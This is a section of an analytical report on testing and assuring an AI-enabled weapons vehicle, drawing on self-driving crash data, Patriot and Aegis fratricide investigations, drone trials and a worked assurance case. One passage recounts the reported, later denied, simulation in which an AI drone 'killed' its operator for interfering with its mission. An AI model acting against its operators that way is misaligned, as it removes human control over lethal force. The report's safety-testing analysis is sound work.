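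*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared about 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver-assistance systems with about 35,000 crashes of human-driven vehicles, matching crashes that happened in similar circumstances. For vehicles with automated driving systems, the odds of a crash were lower than for human drivers in most circumstances but 5.25 times as high at dawn and dusk. Low sun and long shadows are a plausible reason.

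The study compares only vehicles that crashed and does not account for how far each group drove, so its result does not mean that an automated car is five times as likely to crash at dusk. Suppose that human drivers have 500 crashes over 100 million miles and automated cars have 100 over the same distance, with 10 of each group's crashes at dusk. If both groups drive equally far at dusk, their crash rates at that time are identical. But dusk accounts for 10 per cent of the automated cars' crashes and only 2 per cent of the human drivers', so the odds ratio is (10/90) ÷ (10/490), or about 5.4. The study is a good reason to test the example vehicle at dusk, but it does not measure how likely automated cars are to crash then.

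### What Cummings's crash categories show

In her 2026 paper on weapons, Cummings divides self-driving car crashes in California in 2023 into four categories. The last column of the table gives a comparable error by the example vehicle.

| Category | Share of crashes | Typical case | Comparable error by the example vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection | 50% | The car brakes hard for an object that is not there, and another car hits it from behind | It labels a tractor "armoured vehicle" |
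| Unexpected action by others | 33% | The software does not anticipate what another road user will do | It fires as a lorry pulls out in front of the target |
| Missed detection | 10% | The car hits a pole or a gate | It drives into a ditch hidden by dust |
| Planning mistake | 7% | The software detects a cyclist but chooses a path that leads the cyclist to hit the car | It detects soft ground and crosses it anyway |

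Cummings gives the most weight to the first category. She notes that only about 30 per cent of human drivers' crashes involve a vehicle being struck from behind, and concludes that self-driving cars often brake for objects that do not exist. She suggests shadows and low sun as causes.

A rear-end crash suggests a false detection but does not prove one, because a car can be hit from behind whether it brakes for a real child or for a shadow. The driver behind may also have been following too closely or looking at a phone. To tell these cases apart, an investigator would have to compare what the software detected with video of the road. Cummings includes the word "possible" in her name for the category, but she treats the cases as hallucinations in her argument about weapons.

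The percentages are also shares of crashes, so they do not show how often crashes happen. Suppose human drivers have 10 crashes over some distance, and in 3 of them another car hits them from behind. Over the same distance, self-driving cars are also hit from behind 3 times but have only 3 other crashes. Being hit from behind then makes up 50 per cent of their crashes instead of 30 per cent, even though it happens equally often, because they are better at avoiding other kinds of crash.

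NHTSA's long investigation of "phantom braking" in Teslas gives some idea of the harm false braking does. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road and no vehicle ahead in their lane. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the case in June, counts reports on 25,900 of 695,000 vehicles, but no crashes or injuries. This record does not support Cummings's statement that NHTSA opened the investigation because of several deaths and serious injuries. NHTSA states, however, that closing the case is not a finding that no defect exists.

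Cummings also writes that no solution to false braking is known. After Tesla changed its software in early 2022, reports of false braking to NHTSA fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Publicity affects how many owners complain, so the fall may exaggerate the improvement. It still suggests that engineers can reduce false braking, even if they cannot eliminate it.

The record supports her explanation of the cause more strongly, since the complaints about shadows fit it. NHTSA also found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the change from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Removing radar may therefore have contributed to false detections in sunshine as well as to missed detections in glare.

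A carmaker can accept many false detections, because a car that brakes for a shadow usually just annoys its driver. If an army reused such software to choose targets, testers would have to measure its error rates again at the detection setting the weapon uses.

### The Cruise dragging case

Cummings illustrates her second category with an accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian who was crossing a street at night and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but struck her, and she fell underneath it. It then moved towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She spent almost a year in hospital. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars later in October 2023.

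According to Cummings, the software predicted a collision at least seven seconds before it happened, but the taxi did not slow down or sound its horn, and it accelerated towards the predicted point of impact. A cautious human driver would probably have slowed on seeing a person in the road ahead of another car. The taxi had no sensor that could detect someone underneath it. Its accelerometers registered a collision just after a camera detected the pedestrian, but the software did not infer where she was.

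When Cruise recalled its cars, it said the software had classified the impact as a collision with the side of the taxi, and its programmed fallback for that kind of collision was to pull over. Pulling over is sensible after a scrape with another car, but here it made the injuries worse, and the taxi should have stayed where it was. Cummings's explanation, that computer vision has no memory, is too general. Driving software commonly keeps an object on its map for a while after the sensors lose it, and engineers choose for how long.

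Cummings infers from this accident and the crash categories that weapons with AI will have the same weaknesses, including false detections, latent failures and poor handling of uncertainty. She wants people to certify the AI before use because, she says, weapons move too fast for an operator to correct them. The Cruise case supports the inference about kinds of failure, because people also disappear from view in combat. Suppose a farmer walks behind a tank just before the example vehicle fires. If the software deletes everyone its cameras can no longer detect, it will calculate that nobody is near the target.

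Testers can stage this with a moving dummy, hiding it behind the target for two, five and ten seconds and recording whether the vehicle holds its fire each time. They could also knock the dummy over, partly cover it or have a second vehicle push it into the line of fire. One accident is enough reason to run the test, though testers can't estimate from it how often such errors occur.

### Waymo's crash rates against human drivers

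Waymo has published the strongest evidence that automated vehicles can be safe. The main peer-reviewed study is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo (2025). "Rider-only" means that nobody sat at the wheel. The study compares Waymo's crashes up to January 2025, as reported to NHTSA, with human crash rates for the same cities, road types and vehicle types. Injury-causing crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96 per cent less frequent than for human drivers (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99), and junction crashes in which an airbag deployed were 91 per cent less frequent (76 to 98). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more frequent than for human drivers.

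Waymo's later figures have not had the same review. In June, Waymo (2026) reported on more than 220 million miles, up to the end of March. In September, when the total had reached 270 million miles, the company published an update with figures for people outside cars (Waymo (2026)).

| Type of crash | Reduction against human drivers | Miles in the company's total |
|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | 94% | 220 million |
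| Airbag deployed | 82% | 220 million |
| Any reported injury | 82% | 220 million |
| Injury crash involving a pedestrian | 93% | 270 million |
| Injury crash involving a cyclist | 86% | 270 million |
| Injury crash involving a motorcyclist | 82% | 270 million |

The June comparisons include every crash of that type, regardless of fault, so Waymo cannot improve them by blaming other drivers. They also divide crashes by distance, which avoids the main objection to Cummings's percentages, that self-driving cars can have a high share of strange crashes and still have few crashes overall.

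Serious crashes are rare, so estimates of their rate are less certain. Suppose human drivers would have had 50 serious crashes over some distance and an automated fleet had 3. That is a 94 per cent reduction, but a count of 3 is compatible with a long-run average of about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes over that distance. The true reduction could therefore be between about 82 and 99 per cent, which is a large improvement even at the low end.

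Deaths are rarer still. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than the human rate of 2013. Waymo's cars have driven almost that far, 270 million miles, but they have been in fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a speeding car ran into stopped traffic. A fleet with one death would need about 435 million miles to show the same. Neither the calculation nor Waymo's own comparison takes fault into account.

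Waymo also chooses where and when its cars drive. It avoids some severe weather, while the human figures include crashes in such weather. This probably explains little of the difference. For every 100 injury crashes that human drivers would have had, Waymo's cars had 18. If 10 of the 100 happened in weather that Waymo avoids, the comparison becomes 18 against 90, and the reduction falls from 82 to 80 per cent. The human figure would have to be more than five times too high to eliminate the advantage.

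Waymo's miles show that its cars are safe in the cities and weather where the company allows them to operate, but they provide almost no evidence about how the cars would handle a flood or thick fog, when they stay parked. The comparison is also with average drivers, some of whom are drunk, tired or texting, whereas an army would want to know whether its vehicle is safer than a sober, trained crew.

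Remote assistance also limits what the road record shows. Cummings argues that nobody operates a truly self-driving car, because every company has staff who interpret difficult scenes for the cars or drive them remotely. Waymo says that its staff respond to queries from the cars but do not steer them. The distinction hardly matters to a passenger, because the crash rate measures the whole service, including the staff. The example vehicle loses its radio link when the enemy jams it, so the relevant figure would be the crash rate without any help. Waymo's comparison does not separate out unassisted journeys.

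### Errors that do not end in a crash

Some of Waymo's most serious recent errors do not affect its crash rates. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes two recalls in November of what appears to be the entire fleet, 4,488 vehicles. One was for cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. The other was for cars that entered closed freeway lanes, eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. One car drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were deliberately slowing the traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit, so none of the eleven incidents counts towards its crash rate.

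California's motor vehicle department nevertheless called Waymo's freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept driving into active construction zones with workers present. The department banned Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company then stopped using freeways everywhere. The human crash rates on Waymo's safety website are for surface streets, so they would not have been the right comparison for freeway driving.

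Waymo had already filed a recall in July because its cars were entering freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the problem to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the zone, or both. The first would be a planning fault and the second a detection fault, and they need different corrections. Similar incidents in October and November suggest that the company had not solved the problem, although the later closures may have differed from the ones that led to the recall.

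Waymo's quickest remedy for both floods and closed lanes was to restrict the conditions in which its cars drove. It could do this within a day for floods because it owns every car, controls the maps and loses only some fares. An army can similarly stop using a vehicle on certain ground or in certain weather, but only if it has another way to carry out the mission. The enemy may also notice the restriction and exploit it.

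For the same reason, an army testing the example vehicle should count not only unintended engagements but also each departure from the permitted area and each ignored stop command, as California did with the construction zones. If the vehicle leaves its area in 11 trials and finds nothing there to shoot at, it has harmed nobody, but it may fire on the next tractor it meets there.

### What carries over to weapons

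The kinds of failure seen on the road carry over best to the example vehicle, because it would use similar sensors and neural networks. The road cases add to the laboratory tests of sensing by showing what can go wrong afterwards, such as when software discards a pedestrian's track, a warning comes too late, or the vehicle drags someone along the road during a fallback manoeuvre. An army that buys such a vehicle should test for these faults before it has accidents of its own.

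The evidence about human supervision also applies to weapons, though less exactly. Drivers stopped paying attention to cars that usually performed well, and an operator who watches a reliable weapon for weeks may do the same. Soldiers have more training than motorists and work under orders, so the army would have to measure how quickly its own operators notice an error. Trials should include long, uneventful shifts, because an operator who expects a fault in the next ten minutes will be unusually alert.

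Waymo's low crash rate over two hundred million miles does not show how often a weapon would misidentify a target. A taxi's software can avoid a solid object without knowing exactly what it is, but a weapon has to tell one kind of vehicle from another before it fires, such as a bus from an armoured personnel carrier.

Stopping is also safer for a self-driving car than for a military vehicle. The fog stoppages only blocked a street, and the Cruise taxi would have done less harm by standing still. A halted army vehicle may block the column behind it or be captured. Carmakers' evidence about fallbacks is therefore useful mainly for unarmed vehicles on ground that the army controls.

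Road users rarely try to make a car fail, but the few who have tried succeeded easily. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by placing a traffic cone on the bonnet. They did not need to understand the software to discover this method, and it worked on one taxi after another. A crash rate from normal traffic does not indicate how the example vehicle would perform against people looking for a similarly simple way to disable it.

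No army will have comparable mileage either. Waymo's 270 million miles are about 434 million kilometres, or nearly 11 million missions of 40 km. The fleet of 200 vehicles described earlier, with each vehicle driving one mission a day, would take about 150 years to cover that distance. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, so its cars make about as many trips in a day as that fleet would in a year. Waymo can therefore find within days a fault that affects one trip in 100,000, while the army might wait more than a year to see it once. By then, the army would probably have changed the software, or the enemy would have changed its decoys.

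## What military trials and combat have shown

A weapon may fire only a few dozen times in a war, and its owner usually classifies the details. The best-documented case involves Patriot, an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three aircrew. American and British investigators published summaries, and John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, spent years studying the causes.

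Patriot can operate in semi-automatic mode, where a person must authorise each launch, or in automatic mode, where the system fires unless a person stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Patriot works in lower and more crowded airspace, where it is much more likely to misclassify something. The army initially told units not to use the automatic mode, but that changed in the 1991 Gulf War because people could not complete all the steps of a ballistic missile engagement in time.

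### The British Tornado

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait and killed both men aboard. The Patriot computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

Several safeguards had failed together. The first two columns of the table summarise the British inquiry, as reported in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The third column adds a suggested test that could have exposed each weakness.

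| Safeguard | What went wrong | Test that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification rules | They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so a descending Tornado fitted them | Fly friendly aircraft past a battery on normal landing approaches |
| Encrypted identification signal | The Tornado did not reply, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display | Cut the power and check whether the cockpit shows a warning |
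| Unencrypted identification code | The battery had not loaded the codes | Inspect a battery that has lost its link to headquarters |
| Wider picture of the airspace | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States | Operate one battery alone among friendly aircraft |
| Human judgement | The crew had trained to fire early and trust the system, and had little practice with false alarms | Give crews false alarms without warning them |
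| Flight routes | Planners had not allowed for the positions of the batteries | Compare the routes with the missiles' range |

These safeguards were not independent. The missing communications equipment left the crew without information about the wider situation, and the inquiry thought it might also have made the identification codes harder to obtain. The Tornado's encrypted signal passed its check before engine start, but nobody found firm evidence that it replied to any interrogation during the flight. The head of the RAF's Strike Command therefore recommended another check after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of failure.

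Central Command, the American headquarters for the war, found no negligence and concluded that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed the rules of engagement (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004)). The computer had also applied its classification rules correctly, but those rules suited a worldwide list of threats, and the crew needed rules for the missiles Iraq actually had. The system could therefore have passed a test that checked it only against its specification.

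### The American F/A-18

Commanders then told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby. A battery could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". On 2 April, under this arrangement, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

In Hawley's account, the system falsely detected a ballistic missile, an error investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and homed on the F/A-18.

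Central Command's summary, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), gives a different account, in which two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Each one's report made the other two more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

The two accounts call for different tests. If Hawley is right, the standby rule created a hazard, because an order that was harmless in one mode fired a missile in another. Testers could find this by trying every order in every operating state. If Central Command is right, the main fault was that people treated two reports as independent confirmation when both came from the same type of radar and software. Testers would have to give two batteries the same misleading input and see whether anyone questioned the matching reports.

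Investigators may never settle the point. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, wrote that the data were often insufficient to determine exact causes. Good recording equipment might have prevented much of this dispute.

### What earlier testing had found, and what it had missed

The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted identification system performed very poorly, air-defence systems shared too little information, and Patriot's largely automatic way of operating did not suit the conditions. Training exercises had already shown the identification system's failures, and the board was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix.

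*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests had also shown Patriot misclassifying what it tracked. Software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and training and operating procedures did not take the findings into account. Crews continued to believe that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

During design and testing, few people asked which tasks automation would leave to the operators, or whether they could do them. An operator might watch the system make correct decisions for nearly 24 hours and then have a minute to recognise a wrong one. Training consisted mostly of fixed drills, so a crew could pass every assessment without having to question the computer's decisions.

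The army's confidence came partly from the 1991 war, when Patriot appeared to do well against Iraqi Scud missiles. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews a long public dispute over that record, in which two MIT scientists challenged official army studies. There were also anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. The army nevertheless gave crews less training after the war and staffed them with less experienced people. Hawley had warned about this use of automation in an unpublished 1992 paper.

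Test schedules also made it hard to fix the problems that testing found. According to Hawley, thorough evaluation mostly takes place just before a programme's formal decision points, when the design is nearly complete and there is little time or money for changes. If a tester reports at that stage that operators trust the computer too much, fixing the problem would require new displays, new training and another test.

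The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control. Hawley agrees that people should make the firing decisions, but he doubts that adding a supervisor is enough, because people are bad at monitoring a machine that is usually right. In his view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is fully automatic in practice. People also cannot approve each shot during a large missile attack. A requirement for human control therefore needs its own test, such as one that measures how often crews stop a wrong engagement they do not expect.

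It is hard to tell how well the army's corrections worked. After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission, and they launched no more missiles in that campaign. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) states that the army has since corrected the problems. A year later, Hawley, who had worked closely with the system for decades, wrote that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script, and those are the circumstances that matter in war.

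### Two wrong targets out of eleven

American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the 2003 campaign. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of the engagements were mistakes. If each engagement was an independent trial, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that share is 2 to 52 per cent.

The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, however, so Patriot shot down only one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. The share of wrong engagements was high because friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, and Patriot had engaged them all and made the same two mistakes, the share would have been 0.2 per cent.

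The coalition would need a rate below one such shootdown per 41,000 sorties to expect fewer than one in a campaign of this size. By the rule of three, showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 123,000 sorties without a mistake, three times the number in the war. This figure is rough because some aircraft never came near a battery and others passed several. Testers cannot stage anything on this scale with real aircraft, so they have to connect Patriot equipment to simulators that supply realistic numbers of targets and friendly aircraft.

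The record against missiles was good but covered only nine engagements, which the Defense Science Board counted as eight successes and one probable success. Even nine successes in nine attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72 per cent. The Iraqi missiles were also relatively slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds had in 1991, so the result is weaker evidence of performance against harder targets.

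Scharre treats both shootdowns as "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that become inevitable when a complex system's parts interact quickly and unpredictably. The term fits the F/A-18 shootdown better than the Tornado one, because few people would have predicted that interference, a standby rule and an ambiguous order would together cause a missile launch. In the Tornado's case, exercises and tests had already revealed two of the main weaknesses, and Scharre considers the identification failure and the crew's excessive trust preventable. Treating such an accident as inevitable may lead an army to overlook problems its own tests have already found.

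People make similar mistakes without automation. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people aboard. Cummings's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019) notes that one investigation identified 130 human errors behind the shootdown. She argues that an autonomous weapon should have to identify targets better than people do in similar circumstances. The Patriot record cannot show whether the system met that standard, because nobody measured how human crews would have classified the same 41,000 sorties.

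### How the navy runs Aegis

Aegis does a similar job on American warships. Its radar tracks aircraft and missiles, and its computers can launch interceptors automatically. In his 2018 book *Army of None*, Scharre contrasts the navy's practice with the army's use of Patriot. Aegis crews write rules, called doctrine statements, that set how the system treats an object based on features such as its speed, height and direction. A crew might allow automatic fire at missiles skimming the sea towards the ship but require a person's approval for everything else. A physical key can block all launches.

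Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all or nothing and gave operators few points at which to influence an engagement. Aegis rules are easier to test because each one is explicit. Before a ship sails, testers can run a proposed rule against recordings of airliners and friendly jets and count how many it would have marked for attack. The navy also tests new Aegis software at shore sites and in live firings, and crews train together before they deploy.

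These practices have not prevented serious mistakes. On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending as if to attack. The Patriot crews, by contrast, had trusted a wrong classification. Testers have to measure both kinds of error, because training operators to doubt the computer could reduce misplaced trust while increasing errors like the Vincennes crew's.

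In December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and fired at a second. Both aviators in the first jet ejected and survived. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the ship had repeatedly lost Link 16, the radio network American forces use to share positions, in the days and hours beforehand. Crew members also described several faults in the identification system, including outdated displays and replies that did not match the tracked object.

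Much of this resembles the Tornado case 21 years earlier, when identification was also unreliable and the crew was poorly connected to other units and lacked a clear understanding of the situation. Better operating rules cannot compensate for wrong information about which aircraft are friendly. Aegis tests should therefore include days of intermittent faults, because a crew that has grown used to missing data may respond differently from one that suddenly loses its network in a two-hour exercise.

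### Drone boats and other recent trials

The US Navy's recent trials of small uncrewed boats have produced more basic failures. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a boat built by Saronic stalled during a test off California. While officials tried to correct the software, a boat built by BlackSea hit the stalled boat's side, rode over its deck and landed back in the water. In a separate test some weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain, who survived, into the sea. People familiar with the tests blamed software faults and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and another company's autonomy software.

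Stopping is a common fallback for an uncrewed boat, but a stopped boat is also an obstacle. Testers who tried each boat alone could have recorded a safe stop by the first and normal driving by the second, so they needed to run the boats together and make one fail on purpose. The towing accident calls for a different test to check that a boat cannot apply power while people are handling it.

Anduril, an American company that makes drones and military software, has had similar difficulties. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen boats running its software stopped responding during a navy exercise that May. It also described engine damage in a ground test of the Fury combat drone, a fire during a trial of a counter-drone system, and Altius attack drones that performed so poorly in Ukraine that soldiers stopped using them in 2024. Anduril replied that it tests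 constantly, expects failures and uses them to improve its products.

That reply is reasonable for a developmental test, because a programme with no failures is probably testing in easy conditions. It is much weaker for Altius, which Ukrainian soldiers were using in a war. Even in development, a failure is useful only if engineers find its cause and later tests show that they have fixed it. Outsiders could judge Anduril's claim if they knew how many runs each software version had completed and which faults had recurred.

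DOT&E is a more independent source than a manufacturer. The *Director's Introduction* to its 2024 annual report states that realistic conditions in operational tests "routinely reveal new vulnerabilities and failure modes". The minesweeping boat's inadequate hazard warnings, described earlier, are one example.

DOT&E also concedes that dedicated operational tests alone cannot deal with the complexity of AI. It wants to collect data from training, large exercises and even operations, which would cover many more hours of use. But commanders plan exercises to train their units, so they may keep an unreliable vehicle out of the difficult parts. Testers would therefore also need a record of when and why units chose not to use a system.

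### Automated guidance on drones in Ukraine

Autonomous functions have been used far more in combat in Ukraine than on any test range. Many small attack drones there send video to a pilot, and jamming often breaks the radio link near the end of the flight. With automated terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen, and software tracks it in the image and steers the drone into it even if the link fails. A person still selects the target, so the system is semi-autonomous under the American directive. Its hit rate is evidence of how well the software tracks a chosen target, but not of whether software can choose a lawful one.

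Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that such technology raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. A month earlier, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research organisation, had reported that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets. If the 20 to 40 per cent that got through were used as the baseline, the improvement would be about two- to fourfold, rather than the roughly four- to eightfold gain that Bondar's figures imply.

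Most such figures come originally from manufacturers, officials and military units. These sources have good access to the facts, but manufacturers want orders and units may want more drones. None of the figures comes from a controlled comparison in which similar pilots attacked similar targets on the same days, with and without the software.

The choice of which launches to count can change a drone's hit rate as much as the software does. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, 50 crash or are lost to jamming before the software can lock onto a target, and 40 of the rest hit. The manufacturer can correctly report a hit rate of 80 per cent by counting only the remaining 50, and the unit can correctly report 40 per cent by counting all 100. An army planning how many drones to buy needs the 40 per cent figure.

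Jamming matters less after the software has locked on, because the drone no longer needs the pilot's signal. Before then, jamming can keep the drone from getting close enough to lock on, or interrupt the video while the pilot is looking for a target. Weather affects the final approach more directly, because in fog or rain the tracker may lose a vehicle or switch to a similar object beside it. Pilots also tend not to launch small drones in bad weather, so a high average hit rate may include few attempts in fog.

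Survivorship bias also affects the video evidence. A drone that hits its target usually leaves a recording of its approach, while one that loses its link early leaves little footage, and units publish mostly successes. More videos of successful strikes therefore add almost nothing to an estimate of reliability. A useful record would cover every launch and include the weather, the distance at which the software locked on, and what the drone hit.

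### Tests against people who try to deceive the system

In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre describes a trial in which engineers spent several days training a detection system to recognise US Marines. Eight Marines then tried to approach it undetected, and all succeeded by using simple disguises and ways of moving that the system had not encountered.

Eight attempts are far too few to show that a detector is reliable, but they are enough to show a serious weakness. If the attempts were independent, the system's true chance of detecting such an approach was probably below about 31 per cent. The marines found the weakness without studying the software. The trial shows why the people in a test should be free to choose their own behaviour, though it doesn't show how a current system would perform, especially one trained on similar tricks.

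Both sides in Ukraine hide vehicles and build decoys, as armies have long done. Combat also changes how real targets look, because crews add armour, nets and cages, and battle damage removes parts. Testers should therefore measure at least two errors: missing a real tank because it is camouflaged, and attacking a decoy, which can waste a missile or endanger people if the enemy has placed the decoy near them.

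To measure fairly how altering tanks affects detection, testers also need to try the system on ordinary tanks at the same distances and in the same light. If it recognises 57 of 60 ordinary tanks and 21 of 60 altered ones, its detection rate has fallen from 95 to 35 per cent. Without the ordinary tanks, testers could not tell how much of the loss came from the alteration and how much from conditions such as haze.

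DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) in 2025 to make such tests more systematic. It aims to build a team that attacks AI-enabled ground and air vehicles as an enemy might, combining physical deception, electronic warfare and cyber attacks, and measures the effect on the whole system. Much of the earlier research tested neural networks on altered digital images, which cannot show whether an attack still works when distance, light and viewing angle change, or whether another sensor would expose it.

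The results will probably stay secret, since a list of effective deceptions would help an enemy. An outside reviewer could still learn from general figures, such as how far performance fell, how long the team took to find a weakness, and whether the fix worked against a second team.

### Secrecy and candour

The Patriot investigations show how too much secrecy can hide a weapon's failures. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18, and the full Defense Science Board report remained classified. *Blue On Blue*, a television investigation (Riggs, 2004), describes how the army praised Patriot for destroying all nine missiles it engaged while both shootdown inquiries remained secret. Someone who knew only the army's public statements would not have learned of the two mistaken shootdowns.

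Those two mistakes were unusually visible because the victims were allied aircrew, whose bases noticed at once that they were missing and whose governments demanded explanations. If the example vehicle destroyed a tractor behind enemy lines, its own army might never find out, or might record the burnt wreck as an armoured vehicle. Combat records therefore probably undercount unintended engagements, especially those that harm civilians.

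*Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (Wood, 2023) discusses a widely reported story that an AI drone in a US Air Force simulation had "killed" its operator for interfering with its mission. The Air Force said no such simulation had taken place, and the officer who told the story explained that it was a thought experiment. Nathan Wood, a philosopher who studies military technology, argues that even if the simulation had been real, finding such behaviour would have been a success for testing. He worries that if every published failure leads to demands to cancel a project, developers will learn to hide failures or avoid the tests that produce them.

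Wood gives the example of six F-22 fighters whose navigation, fuel and communications systems failed as they crossed the International Date Line in 2007. Engineers corrected the fault quickly. He suggests that, under enough public pressure, a manufacturer that knew of such a fault might simply have kept its aircraft away from the line until a war required them to cross it.

The incentive Wood describes is plausible, but his examples are hypothetical, and the Patriot record suggests the opposite. Exercises had revealed the identification problem, and operational tests had revealed the misclassifications. Neither finding received much publicity, and neither problem was fully corrected before three people died. Wood also wants transparency and accepts harsh criticism of failures that persist in deployed systems. His argument supports protecting engineers who report a fault during development,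 but it gives an army much less reason to withhold information about a fault that remains when soldiers receive the weapon.

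## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

No single kind of evidence could show that the example vehicle causes an unintended engagement on fewer than 1 in 1,000 missions. Live trials are too few, simulators leave things out, proofs cover only what someone can write down, and the road and combat records come from other machines. Officials therefore need to combine the evidence, usually in an assurance case.

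*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of an assurance case. The claims state what must be true for the system to be acceptable, the evidence is what testers have observed, and the argument explains why the test results should still hold when the system is in service. The argument is easy to leave out because a set of passed tests looks convincing without it.

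### An assurance case for fog

Suppose the army wants to approve the example vehicle for use on farmland in fog, with visibility of 100 to 300 metres. The overall claim is that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such missions (0.1 per cent) end in an unintended engagement. The table divides this claim into four smaller ones. The figures are invented, and each limit has a confidence level of 95 per cent.

| Claim | Evidence | Argument that it applies in service | Limit on risk per mission |
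|---|---|---|---|
| The software never sends a firing command while its estimated position is outside the box | Mathematical proof | The code on the vehicle is the code that engineers proved | None, if the argument holds |
| The vehicle detects a serious position error before it fires | It detected all 299 faults that testers created, and such faults affect 1 mission in 50 | The created faults resemble those in service | 0.02% |
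| It does not attack civilian vehicles | It mislabelled 1 of 20,000 different vehicles in pictures with artificial fog, and it meets 2 per mission | Artificial fog affects the network as real fog does (weakest link) | 0.05% |
| It holds its fire when someone enters the line of fire | It did so in all 149 staged trials in fog, and this happens on 1 mission in 100 | People in service move like the dummies in the trials | 0.02% |

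The limits add up to 0.09 per cent, just inside the target. Testers can add them even if the failures are linked, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their chances. Adding them reduces the guaranteed confidence from 95 per cent for each limit to 85 per cent for the total. Restoring it to 95 per cent would take over a third more trials.

The argument about artificial fog is the weakest part of the evidence. Suppose testers also have recordings of 300 different civilian vehicles in natural fog, and the network made no mistakes on them. By the zero-failure bound, it could still mislabel up to 1 per cent of such vehicles. That would put the upper limit on the risk at 2 per cent of missions, 20 times the whole permitted risk. Without the artificial fog, testers would need about 12,000 vehicles in real fog. An easier step is to recreate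 the 300 recordings with artificial fog and compare the network's confidence scores on the two sets. Large differences would mean that the other 20,000 pictures are weak evidence about real fog.

The case also has no claim about a tank crew trying to surrender, and in fog the vehicle might not detect a white flag until it was very close. No amount of evidence for the four existing claims would fill this gap, so a reviewer has to look for missing claims as well as check whether each one made is true. The Cruise accident, for example, is a good reason to add a claim about people who move out of the sensors' view.

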